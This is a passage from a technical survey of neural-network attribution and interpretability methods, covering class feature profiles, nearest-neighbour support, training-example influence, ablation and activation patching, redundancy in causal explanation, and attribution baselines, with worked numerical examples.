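Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019), in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, applied this idea to CaffeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Their features are the 256 feature maps of its last convolutional layer, conv5. Each map is a 13-by-13 grid of activations recording where one pattern appears in the image. The method has five steps:

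1. Take the largest activation in each map. This gives 256 numbers and ignores where each pattern appears.
2. Normalise each number by that map's average over training images, because some maps run much higher than others. Count the map as active if the result is above 2.
3. For each class, count how often each map is active in 100 training images, and keep the five most frequent maps.
4. For a new image, look up the five maps for the class the network chose, and keep those that are also active in the image.
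5. Show at most three of these, choosing the ones with the highest normalised activations.

If $a_i$ is 1 when map $i$ is active in the new image, and $q_i(\hat y)$ is 1 when map $i$ is on the list for the predicted class $\hat y$, then step 4 keeps the maps for which

$$e_i = a_i \, q_i(\hat y) = 1 .$$

A person then looks at images that activate each map and describes the map in words. One map often responds to several patterns, so a description can be "human legs, animal legs or beige". Of the five maps on the list for "ambulance", two respond to red-and-white colouring, one to windows and two to tyres.

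To check that the listed maps matter, Kuwajima and colleagues deleted maps by setting them to zero and measured accuracy on a sample class. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the class's frequent maps, but fell much less when they deleted maps at random. This comparison favours the frequent maps because a random map is often only weakly active, and deleting a weak activation changes little. A harder test would have been to delete equally active maps that were not on the list.

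### Checking the features against the image and the label

Kuwajima and colleagues also asked crowd workers about the explanations, using ten images from each of 32 classes. In half of the 12,800 tasks, workers saw the image and the feature descriptions but not the label, and judged whether the descriptions fitted the image. In the other half, they saw the label and the descriptions but not the image, and judged whether an object with those features would belong to the class. Twenty workers answered each question.

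On average, 75% of the workers agreed that the features fitted the image, and 70% agreed that they fitted the label. Agreement was mostly high when the network was right but varied much more when it was wrong. The network assigned its own answers a mean probability of 0.48, which isn't comparable with the other two figures because it doesn't measure agreement.

The two agreement figures are also hard to interpret without a control, such as descriptions of randomly chosen features. A description with two or three alternatives fits many pictures, and "beige" alone would fit a good number.

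The mismatches were more informative. If the features don't fit the image, the layers up to conv5 may have failed to detect the right patterns. If they fit the image but not the label, the later layers may be at fault. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest adding layers to whichever part is at fault, but they did not retrain a network to test this. The table gives three of the errors they examined. The last comes from an earlier version of the work, Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017), *Network Analysis for Explanation*.

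| Image | Network's answer | Features shown | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird on roof tiles | Snake | Squiggles | The wavy tile edges took up more of the picture than the bird |
| Groenendael, a black dog | Flat-coated retriever, another black dog | Nearly the same as for a groenendael | Too few training images to learn what separates the breeds |
| Oscilloscope with the label "analog clock" | Cassette player | Rounded shapes, small boxes, square windows | Possibly a wrong label in the dataset |

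Some mismatches came from the descriptions themselves. For a correctly classified image of a cassette player, two maps that may have been responding to the speakers had descriptions such as "rubber tires", so workers saw no connection with the label.

### Class profiles from sparse autoencoders

Work from 2026 replaces the list of five maps with a profile, the average activation of every feature over a class's training images. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer's summary of each image. It has 7,680 features, of which 128 are active at a time. They compare a new image with the profile of the predicted class, using only the 15% of features that are strongest in that profile. If $P_i$ is the fraction of the image's activation on these features that falls on feature $i$, and $Q_i$ is the same fraction for the profile, the mismatch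 is

$$\sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i} .$$

Suppose a class has three such features, which usually account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the activation. An image with a 30%, 30% and 40% split has a mismatch of 0.35. An image with the usual split but half the usual strength has a mismatch of 0, because the formula ignores overall strength. That omission is odd, since Oh and colleagues themselves found that images of unfamiliar things activated the predicted class's features more weakly than real members of the class did.

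Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a simpler measure at several layers. At each layer $l$, they take the cosine similarity between the image's activations $z_l$ and the predicted class's profile $\mu_{\hat c,l}$,

$$s_l = \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert} ,$$

and average the results. The similarity is 1 when the activations are in the same proportions as the profile.

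With a vision transformer, this average was higher 92.4% of the time for a randomly chosen image of a class in the training data than for a randomly chosen image of something else. The figure was 75.3% for the network's highest logit and 89.4% for the best of the other methods. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the average's lead over the best other method shrank to 0.3 percentage points.

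Karmacharya and colleagues also put a version of the crowd workers' first question to the language model GPT-5.5. The model first described the features, then judged whether the descriptions of an image's strongest features fitted the image. The descriptions fitted familiar images better than unfamiliar or corrupted ones, especially in the later layers. The unfamiliar and corrupted images provide a point of comparison that the 2019 study lacked, though the same model wrote and judged the descriptions. Karmacharya and colleagues caution that a mismatch in a later layer may have begun in an earlier one.

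### Support from neighbouring examples

A profile can summarise a varied class poorly. For example, the average of front and rear views of dogs may resemble neither view. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid averaging by looking for individual training examples that resemble the new case.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, do this at every layer of a trained network. They find the 75 training examples whose activations at that layer are most similar to those of the new input, and collect their labels. The nonconformity of a candidate label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

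$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\big| ,$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of labels found at layer $\lambda$. To judge whether a count is high, they compare it with the counts for a separate set of labelled inputs, the calibration set $A$:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|} .$$

The method chooses the label with the largest $p_j$ and calls that value the credibility of the answer. Credibility can be low even when most neighbours have the chosen label, because ordinary images usually have much more uniform neighbours. Suppose an image has 300 neighbours across a network's four layers, and 270 of them are dogs. If only 60 of 750 calibration images have 30 or more neighbours with the wrong label, the credibility of "dog" is 60/750, or 0.08.

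Replacing the network's usual last step with this method changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on three image datasets. For distorted images and images of classes outside the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the ordinary networks gave their answers probabilities of 20% to 50%.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used the neighbours to score individual words. Their conformity score $c(x,y)$ is the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class $y$. The score of a word is how much conformity drops when they leave it out:

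$$g(w_i) = c(x,y) - c(x_{-i},y) .$$

If 90% of a film review's neighbours are positive, and removing the word "charming" lowers that to 60%, "charming" scores 0.30. The table compares this method with a gradient method and with measuring how much the network's probability drops when a word is left out. The first row covers film-review sentences averaging 20 words. The second covers 66 positive sentences to which Wallace and colleagues added "terribly" as an intensifier, as in "terribly impressive". A rank of 1 means "terribly" counted most strongly against the positive answer.

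| | Conformity | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted per sentence | 3.65 | 5.79 | 5.32 |
| Average rank of "terribly" | 7.9 | 1.68 | 1.1 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that conformity picks out fewer irrelevant words, and its scores agree better with how people read the sentences. But conformity explains a classifier that decides by an input's nearest neighbours. If "terribly" really lowers the probability that the ordinary network gives to "positive", the other two methods are right about that network.

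The method also helps find shortcuts in training data. In a dataset of sentence pairs, certain words in the second sentence give away whether it contradicts the first. One such word, "no", had an average rank of 2.53 by conformity and 5.74 by probability, where 1 is the most important. This difference is expected because conformity depends on the labels of similar training examples.

Like other methods that remove one feature at a time, conformity may give no word a high score when a review expresses praise in four different ways. Wallace and colleagues also could not make sense of the neighbours their networks found for text, although neighbours make intuitive explanations for pictures.

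### Weights on individual training examples

Counting neighbours treats the closest and the seventy-fifth closest alike. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, as a 2018 paper called its networks, instead predict from a sum over training examples that gives closer ones more weight. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, study a similar last layer, whose output is

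$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}} .$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between the new input and example $i$ in the network's last feature space, $y_i$ is the example's label, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The weights add up to 1, so each weight is exactly that example's share of the answer. If two dog examples have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a cat example has 0.2, the probability of "dog" is 0.8.

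We can also calculate the effect of removing an example. Removing the first dog leaves weights of 0.3 and 0.2, so the probability of "dog" falls to 0.6. Removing the cat instead raises it to 1. Wang and Sabuncu call an example helpful if removing it makes the correct answer less likely, and harmful if removing it makes that answer more likely. Making this distinction requires the true label, so it is useful for examining errors afterwards. For one misclassified flower, the most harmful examples were sunflowers of a similar colour and shape, and the most helpful were flowers of the right species in other colours.

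Using the exact weights reduces accuracy little or not at all. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the error rate was 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary last layer. On the more general CIFAR-100, the ordinary layer was slightly better. The average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy on the birds was 3.3 points, compared with 20.2 for the ordinary layer. But a standard correction to the ordinary layer's probabilities reduced its gap to 2.7, so better calibration is not a strong reason to prefer the exact weights.

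Most networks don't have such a layer, so other methods estimate the role of training examples afterwards. Influence functions estimate how the loss on the new input would change if a training example had been given more weight in training. TracIn compares how training on the training example and on the new input would change the network's parameters. Representer points compare the two inputs' last-layer activations and weight the similarity by the training example's effect on that layer.

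Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, tested three other methods for explaining a decision with training examples and found that they tend to give the same examples for every input of a class. When slight noise was added to training images, these methods retrieved the original at most 10% of the time. Their own method, HD-Explain, looks for training examples that resemble the input both in their raw values and in how the network's output responds to those values. It retrieved the original more than 80% of the time, but did less well on mirror images, whose pixels no longer line up with the original's.

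A method scores well on this test by finding the most similar example, which may not be the one that influenced the network most. Sarvmaili and colleagues also had to restrict influence functions and TracIn to the last layer because they require so much computation. The results are evidence that HD-Explain can find similar past examples, but not that it identifies which ones caused the network's answer.

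*NObSP* (2026) uses attribution scores to retrieve past examples. It gives each input a vector of feature contributions to the predicted class and finds the training examples whose vectors point in the most similar direction. In these examples, the features contributed in similar proportions, even if the inputs look different.

### Whether a match supports the answer

Frequency within a class is only an association. If most dogs in the training data stand on grass, a grass detector will be among the usual features of "dog", even if it has no effect on the later layers. Kuwajima and colleagues address this with the deletion test, and some researchers define support by this kind of intervention. But the test deleted a class's frequent maps as a group, so it cannot show that each map contributed to the answer on a given image, or whether a map counted for or against that answer.

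Another objection is that a feature common to all classes doesn't favour any one of them. In the dog-and-cat example, suppose the average dog has activations of 1.6 for fur, 1.2 for ears, 0.4 for collar and 0.5 for whiskers, and the average cat has 1.4, 0.8, 0 and 1.5. The cosine similarities are as follows.

| Picture | Match with "dog" | Match with "cat" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
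| With whiskers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.858 |
| Fur and ears only | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.858 |

Both pictures match the predicted class well, but the first matches "cat" equally well. A method that checks only the predicted class would miss this.

Kuwajima and colleagues' threshold offers some protection. If normalising means dividing by the average, a map can be active in at most half of the images, because a non-negative quantity cannot exceed twice its average more often than that. A map that responds to everything therefore cannot be frequent in every class, but a fur map can still be frequent for many kinds of animal, as the two black dogs show.

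Oh and colleagues took the top 5% of features for each of 1,000 classes and found almost no overlap between classes, except for related ones such as breeds of cat. Random sets of this size would also overlap by less than 3%, so the low overlap alone is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, but it does show that few of them are common to many classes. The exceptions matter because a network is most likely to confuse related classes.

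A more direct remedy is to subtract the match with the rival class. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) does this for nearest-neighbour classifiers. It scores each feature by its distance from neighbours of the other class minus its distance from neighbours of the predicted class. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, rewrite such classifiers as equivalent neural networks, so that layer-wise relevance propagation can trace a decision back to the input features. Each unit in the first layer compares the input $x$ with one example $u$ of the first class and one example $v$ of the second:

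$$z = \lVert x-v\rVert^2 - \lVert x-u\rVert^2 = \sum_f \big[(x_f-v_f)^2-(x_f-u_f)^2\big] .$$

Suppose $x$ is the picture with whiskers, $u$ is a dog and $v$ is a cat. If fur has a value of 2.0 in all three, it contributes nothing. If whiskers have a value of 1.5 in the picture and the cat but 0.5 in the dog, they contribute 0 − 1 = −1. A comparison with past examples can therefore show opposition as well as support, while a list of the predicted class's usual features can show only support.

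Another problem is that some match is almost certain, because the method uses the network's own answer to choose the list of features, and the activations that match also produced that answer. When CaffeNet mistook the bird for a snake, the method looked up the usual features of snakes and found one of them in the roof tiles. Oh and colleagues saw the same effect with nature photographs from outside the training classes. The photographs that the network classified as plant pots activated the features of "plant pot" and hardly any of those of "rosehip".

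The usual defence is that the true label is unknown when the network is in use, and the aim is to explain the answer it gave. The degree of match is still informative, since the activations were weaker than for real plant pots. Papernot and McDaniel's method calculates support for every possible label from the labels of similar training examples, so its answer can differ from the network's. However, it still uses the network's activations to decide which examples are similar. If the later layers represent the roof tiles as a snake, the most similar examples in those layers will be snakes, and only the earlier layers can show a disagreement.

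*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) takes handwritten digits in the Kannada script and shows typical examples of the class the network predicted, instead of the nearest neighbours. When the network has misread a digit, these examples look unlike it, and someone who cannot read the script can see the difference.

A correct decision can still match the class's usual features poorly. Kuwajima and colleagues built their lists from the 100 training images in each class with the highest predicted probability for the correct label, so the lists describe the easiest cases. A photo of a dog from behind may activate few of the usual features, even if the tail is enough for the network to recognise the dog.

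## Support as the effect of changing a feature

Researchers can test whether a common feature such as the grass detector influences the answer "dog" by switching it off inside the network and checking whether the score for "dog" changes. Many who study the inner workings of language models define a feature's support for an answer as how much removing the feature would lower the answer's score. On this definition, attribution scores are predictions of an intervention's effect, and an experiment can show them to be wrong.

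*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains that this view rests on the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation. In Lewis's theory, one event causally depends on another if it would happen with the other and would not happen without it. Anyone with access to a network's activations can check such a claim by changing one of them and rerunning the network, which can't be done with history.

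### Ablation, patching and steering

Let $M(a)$ be the output score when the features have activations $a$. Ablation replaces the activation of feature $i$ with a neutral value $r_i$ and measures the drop in the score:

$$\Delta_i = M(a) - M(a \text{ with } a_i \text{ replaced by } r_i) .$$

A feature supported the answer if its effect is positive and opposed it if its effect is negative. The neutral value may be zero or the feature's average over other texts. Mueller notes that zero is hard to justify for ordinary units but suits sparse autoencoder features, which are off by default.

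Single ablation changes one feature, and joint ablation changes several at once. In the dog-and-cat layer, setting fur to zero lowers the log-odds of "dog" from 1.8 to 0.2, an effect of 1.6. Setting whiskers to zero raises the log-odds from 1.8 to 3.0, an effect of −1.2. Setting both to zero lowers the log-odds to 1.4, an effect of 0.4, which is the sum of the two single effects. These effects all equal the attribution scores because the layer is linear.

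Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value on another input. For example, a language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". A researcher runs the model on "The managers", records one unit's activation, and then runs the model on "The manager" with that unit set to the recorded value. The unit's effect is the resulting change in the difference between the two logits ("is" minus "are"). A unit that has the same activation on both phrases has no effect in this test, even if the model could not produce a sensible verb without it.

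Steering adds to a feature's activation, or adds the feature's direction to the network's internal state, whether or not the feature was present. Raising the collar feature's activation by 1 raises the log-odds of "dog" by 1.0, even on a picture with no collar. Steering therefore measures the effect a feature could have, which may differ from the effect it had. The result also depends on the sign of the change. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test network in which a learned feature pointed in the opposite direction to the true one. Steering in the wrong direction moved the output into the flat part of a ReLU, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

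### When either feature is enough

The main difficulty for this view is redundancy. In the earlier saturated example, the output is 1 if either of two features is present. The table compares this example with a network that multiplies two features and so needs both.

| Features present | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
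| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the features together has an effect of 1 in both networks, but the effects of ablating each feature alone add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, so single effects lack completeness.

Philosophers call the redundant case overdetermination, and their standard example is a victim hit by two fatal shots at once. In a related case, preemption, one cause stops another from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has bad credit and applies to a lender that refuses women without checking their credit. If Alice had been a man, the lender would have run the check and still refused the loan. Changing only her gender would not change the outcome, even though she was refused because of it. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers systematically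 miss redundant causes because they rely on tests of this kind.

One response is to remove features together. The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either feature is enough, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are needed, so it distinguishes the two cases. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs. If any one of three features is enough, removing only two has no effect, so the test must cover sets of three, of which there are 161,700.

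Another reply is to hold part of the actual situation fixed while changing the rest. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation lets us hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. Changing her gender then gets the loan approved, so her gender is a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that holding other values fixed keeps the imagined case as close as possible to the actual one. This handles preemption well but helps less with overdetermination. In the saturated example, a single ablation already holds the second feature at its actual value. The smallest set of features whose change alters the output is still the pair, so each feature is only part of a cause.

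We could also use the Shapley value, which is 0.5 for each feature in the saturated example. But neither removing one feature nor removing both changes the output by 0.5, so this average isn't the effect of any intervention we could make.

The most consistent reply is to accept the zeros. If someone plans to delete one feature and leave the other, an effect of 0 is correct. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes effects as relative to a chosen intervention and a chosen output. On this reading, asking how much a feature supports the answer is incomplete without specifying what happens to the other features. The drawback is that a feature then has a separate effect for each intervention instead of a single support score.

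A feature can also strongly affect a second feature that affects the answer, yet have no effect on the answer itself. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life.

Measuring effects only on a network's output can miss how its features build on one another. Pythia 70M, a small language model, has a feature that helps it continue "1, 2, 3" with "4". An earlier study measured effects only on the model's choice of word and found nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature's own activation and found that detectors for particular numbers feed detectors for sequences of numbers, which feed detectors for increasing sequences.

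### Predicting effects from slopes

Measuring every effect exactly takes a separate run of the network for each feature. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a prediction from the slope. If an intervention changes an activation by $\delta$, the predicted change in the output is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta ,$$

where $\nabla_a M$ is the slope of the output with respect to the activation. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all features. Gradient times input is the special case in which the intervention sets the feature to zero, apart from the sign.

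The prediction fails when the slope changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder},$$

where $\Delta$ is here the true change in the output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Suppose the output is the square of an activation, and an intervention raises the activation from 1 to 3. The output rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts 2 × 2 = 4. The curvature term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and adding it gives the correct 8. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the prediction to get a reliability score. Here it is 4/4 = 1, a warning that the error may be as large as the prediction.

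In one study, most of the error came from the layers after the patched unit, and hardly any from the unit's own nonlinear function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the single unit, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the unit's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Correcting for the whole network's curvature in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

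The one-step correction would fail on the saturated example. At (1, 1) the output is flat in every direction, so the slope and the curvature are both zero. The corrected prediction for removing both features is therefore still 0, but the true change is −1. (Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth function, and this one is not smooth.) Taking many small steps would work because some of them would fall on the sloping part.

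Something similar happens in a transformer's attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score behind it has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.01, this is 4.6, and the slope at the starting point reveals little about the effect of such a change.

How well the predictions work depends heavily on the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared predicted and measured effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing normalisation layers, a leading suspected cause of such failures, did not improve the predictions in GPT-2 Small.

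Measuring a few effects exactly is a safeguard that takes little compute. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses the median error in a small measured sample to adjust the predictions for the other features, then checks the largest predictions directly. The adjustment can correct errors that many features share, but a feature with an unusual error still needs its own measurement.

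Accurately predicting the effect of changing each feature alone also doesn't show the effect of changing several together. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found that attribution patching identified the attention heads with large effects in Llama-3.1-70B quite well. But it used a separate experiment, which removed more and more heads together, to measure how the selected heads contributed to the model's behaviour.

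### Scores that explain a separate classifier

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared several attribution methods, using 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters. They used the scores to explain two sentiment classifiers, which had accuracies of 76% and 74%, but their interventions acted on GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

The table gives rank correlations for the small neural network classifier across 116 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed steered these features one at a time at the last token of each sentence.

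| Method | Agreement with the other two methods | Prediction of the effect's size | Prediction of the signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 and 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 and 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.42 and 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods agreed with one another far better than any of them agreed with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right. All three explained the same classifier, and if GPT-2 works differently from that classifier, they can all be wrong about GPT-2.

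These scores were averages over 2,000 sentences. Scores for single sentences did better on direction and beat the averages in 88% of sentences for the linear classifier and 92% for the neural network. But the averages may have been at an unusual disadvantage. For the linear classifier, a feature's averaged score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in the 100 baseline sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of this difference is largely chance. The classifier's plain weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects.

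Natural sentences do not show which features ought to matter, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. They either deleted the only sentiment word or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They checked whether the features whose activations had changed got higher scores than randomly chosen ones, using AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

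| Edit | GPT-2's output moved the expected way | AUROC of single-sentence SHAP | Correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment added | 70% | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment deleted | 77% | 0.520 | 0.254 |

GPT-2's output changed slightly more reliably after the deletions than after the additions, but the scores could not locate the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a feature leaves almost nothing to score or ablate once it has switched off.

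The study covers only one task and one layer of a small, old model, and few of its correlations are statistically reliable. Xie and Al-Moubayed also chose the steering strength by its effect on another classifier. The greatest limitation is that a classifier can predict sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 never uses when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful".

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how far a classifier's predictions can differ from what the language model does. Suppose two features have the same activation on every ordinary input, and the network's output equals the second feature's activation. A classifier given only the first feature will predict that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but raising it alone leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary inputs can't reveal the mistake because the two activations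 are always equal on them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, unless we restrict what kind of function the network might be, no statistic computed from natural activations and outputs determines the effect of pushing activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary.

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating a single feature in four language models. One used the slope of a linear classifier, and the other used the slope of the language model's own output. Among ablations that had any effect, the model's own slope predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the classifier's slope did in 17% to 35%. On GPT-2 the figures were 92% and 21%. The classifier did worse than guessing partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The classifier used only the last token, so it predicted zero for features that were active only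 earlier in the text.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the answer. The slope of the model's output with respect to each feature closely predicted both results.

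Much of the failure Xie and Al-Moubayed found therefore likely came from explaining the wrong system, though the tasks and features differed. The slope predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly and usually gave the right sign for steps as large as a feature's highest observed activation. But at five times that size, most measured effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted magnitude.

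### Scores from combinations of features

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, removed words from the input of the model under study instead of using a separate classifier. The models have 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and return a probability for each answer on a fixed list without generating text. Running a model on hundreds of reduced versions of a text takes only a few seconds.

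Leave-one-out, the simplest method, removes one word at a time and scores each word by the resulting drop in probability. LIME and KernelSHAP remove many random combinations of words and fit a linear model to the results. Delaunay compared the methods by comprehensiveness, the average drop in probability after removing the top-ranked 1% to 50% of words. With the smallest model on sentence pairs, comprehensiveness was 0.591 for leave-one-out, 0.663 for LIME, 0.658 for KernelSHAP and 0.195 for a random ranking. Another test kept only the top-ranked words, and a third deleted words one by one until none were left. LIME and KernelSHAP usually did better than leave-one-out on these tests too.

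Such tests favour the combination methods in one respect, because comprehensiveness mostly measures the effect of removing several words at once. Leave-one-out gives, by definition, the exact effect of removing one word, but it never removes several together.

Delaunay also built cases with a known answer by adding rules to the model's instructions. For example, the model might have to call a routine medical note "immediate" if it contained "velvet" or "cobalt". The table gives the share of trigger words that each method ranked at the top in cases where the model followed the rule.

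| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two words is enough | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three words is enough | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Both words are needed | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |

The second row shows the saturated example in a working language model. Leave-one-out did better than the pure example suggests, presumably because removing one trigger still lowered the probability slightly. With three triggers, LIME did even worse than leave-one-out, so trying combinations is not enough, and the way a method weights them also matters. The samples are small, with 28 cases for each rule where one word was enough.

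KernelSHAP identifies the trigger words but gives them equal credit whether either word is enough or both are needed. To tell these rules apart, Delaunay measured interactions between pairs of words. This identified the two-word "either" rule in 82% of cases on the probability scale and in all cases on the log-odds scale. For the three-word rule, the rates were 57% and 89%, respectively.

The scale matters because some saturation occurs only in the final step from logits to probabilities. Delaunay gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, where removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. When the network saturates earlier, as in the two-feature example, the logit does not change either, so log-odds don't show the effect.

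Leave-one-out did better on some tests. In medical notes made from templates, 55% to 56% of its top-ranked words came from the sentences with the decisive symptoms, compared with 48% to 49% for KernelSHAP. Most of these notes contained only one or two such symptoms, so there was less redundancy to mask the effect of removing one. Leave-one-out also agreed more closely with the words people marked as reasons in sentence pairs.

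### Training a network for its own tests

Removing a word creates a text that the model may never have met in training, and its reaction may reflect confusion more than the word's role. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore put two conditions on a faithful score. Agreement requires the predicted change in the logit to be close to the measured one:

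$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi ,$$

where $\ell_y$ is the logit of word $y$ and $\xi$ is the error someone is willing to tolerate. Validity requires the model's training to have covered the states that the intervention produces. Most attribution methods explain a finished model that was never trained for these tests, so Madsen and colleagues propose to change the training.

Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in words that a mask token has replaced, so masking a word to test its influence gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. To score words, they use integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. They describe the path from baseline to word as made up of states the model encountered in training. This is clear for the two ends, but the points between them are blends of a mask and a word, which masking never produces. An integrated-gradients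 score also need not equal the effect of masking that word alone.

Agreement is much stronger for the model's concepts. Just before the output, Steerling-8B rewrites its internal state as a sum of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger set of unlabelled ones and a remainder. The step from there to the logits is linear, so the logit of each word is

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^{\top} W_y + \text{unlabelled concepts} + \text{remainder} ,$$

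where $k_i$ is the activation of labelled concept $i$, $K_i$ its direction and $W_y$ the output weights for word $y$. Removing a concept at this point changes the logit by exactly its term, just as removing fur did in the dog-and-cat layer. The remainder has to stay fixed during the test. It is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so recomputing it would put the missing contribution straight back.

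The exact sums start at the concepts and do not show how the earlier layers computed them. A concept can also encode information that is missing from its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but its label would mislead the reader.

Two words can be redundant even for a model trained on masked text. If the model needs only one of them to make its decision, masking either word alone changes nothing. The training makes this result trustworthy, but masking both words together is still necessary to find out that they mattered.

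Steerling-8B remains competitive despite its constraints. It scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

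## What stands in for an absent feature, and how related features share support

Steerling-8B was trained on text with masked words, so a mask is a natural stand-in for a missing word. Most networks have no equivalent. A network with ten inputs needs ten numbers, and nobody can leave one out without retraining it, so the stand-in has to be an ordinary input value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that this makes the placeholder indistinguishable from a real input with the same value.

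### Constant, blurred and sampled stand-ins

Zero is the most common stand-in for an absent feature. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a network that predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent an unknown level. If a patient's level were zero, integrated gradients would give it a score of 0, because it would not differ from the baseline. For the same reason, the black parts of a killer whale in an image get a score of 0 when the baseline is black. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) notes that in tables, zero can also be the code for a category.

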